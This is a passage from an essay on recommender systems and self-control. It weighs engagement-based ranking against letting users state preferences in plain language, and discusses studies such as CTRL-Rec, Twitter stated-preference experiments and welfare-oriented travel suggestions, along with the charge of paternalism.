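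Recommendations also don't always narrow what an individual does. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes a simulation by other researchers in which suggestions about where to go next led each person to visit a wider variety of places, but also concentrated visits on the most popular ones. A dieter who always walks past the same bakery might find a salad bar this way. Whether a loop strengthens a lapse probably depends on how often the system suggests something that her record doesn't already favour.

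### Asking people what they want

The obvious remedy is to let people say what they want to see. Many platforms already have a "see less often" button or something similar, but according to Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, people rarely use these controls and the controls often don't work. Their own system accepts requests in ordinary language, such as a request for no political content after 8 p.m. A language model judges how well many sample items would satisfy many sample requests, and a faster program learns to imitate its judgements. The system then ranks items by roughly

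$$\text{score} = \text{predicted engagement} + w \times \text{fit with the request},$$

where $w$ sets how much the request counts.

In a study with 19 users of the film website Letterboxd, people felt more in control and more satisfied with their recommendations than with the usual filters, and their engagement didn't fall. This is encouraging, but 19 people are too few to rule out a moderate fall, and choosing a film doesn't test willpower much. The conflict between engagement and stated preferences was larger on Twitter. Anwar and colleagues describe an experiment by Smitha Milli and others in which political tweets chosen according to stated preferences left users more satisfied, and with fewer negative emotions, than tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm.

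A request is also a choice that someone makes at a particular time. A man who asks a delivery app at noon to hide desserts may search for cheesecake at ten that night, contradicting his earlier request. The formula resolves this conflict through the value of $w$, which cannot be determined from data on his orders, however much the app collects. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could let users set $w$ themselves.

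People who take choices at face value will object that it is paternalistic for a system to rank salad above the cheesecake a man usually buys. The objection has some force against designs like Anwar and colleagues', in which the platform may steer people using estimates of their "enrichment" that they never see. If the estimate is wrong, someone who is happy eating cheesecake gets worse suggestions and has no way to find out why. Brown's answer is to make recommenders explainable as well as controllable.

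One reply is that a ranking can't be neutral, because something has to come first. Ranking by engagement also favors some options over others, and for someone who struggles with temptation, it often favors what they crave. This justifies using more than past orders to decide what goes at the top, but not hiding the cheesecake from someone who searches for it.

Uğurel and Yabe propose a more modest rule for suggestions such as restaurants. The system recommends a place only if the benefit of going is likely enough to outweigh the burden of the journey. Otherwise, it can suggest something safer or say nothing and leave the person to choose. Saying nothing is hard to call paternalistic, but it does little to help a dieter who usually chooses the donut shop.

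Restrictions that people choose for themselves are easier to defend. The participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment voluntarily set their own time limits. But a platform that waits for requests will miss naive users like those in the studies of commitment. And a delivery app that treated stated preferences as final would show only the lowest-calorie meals to a woman with anorexia who asked for them.
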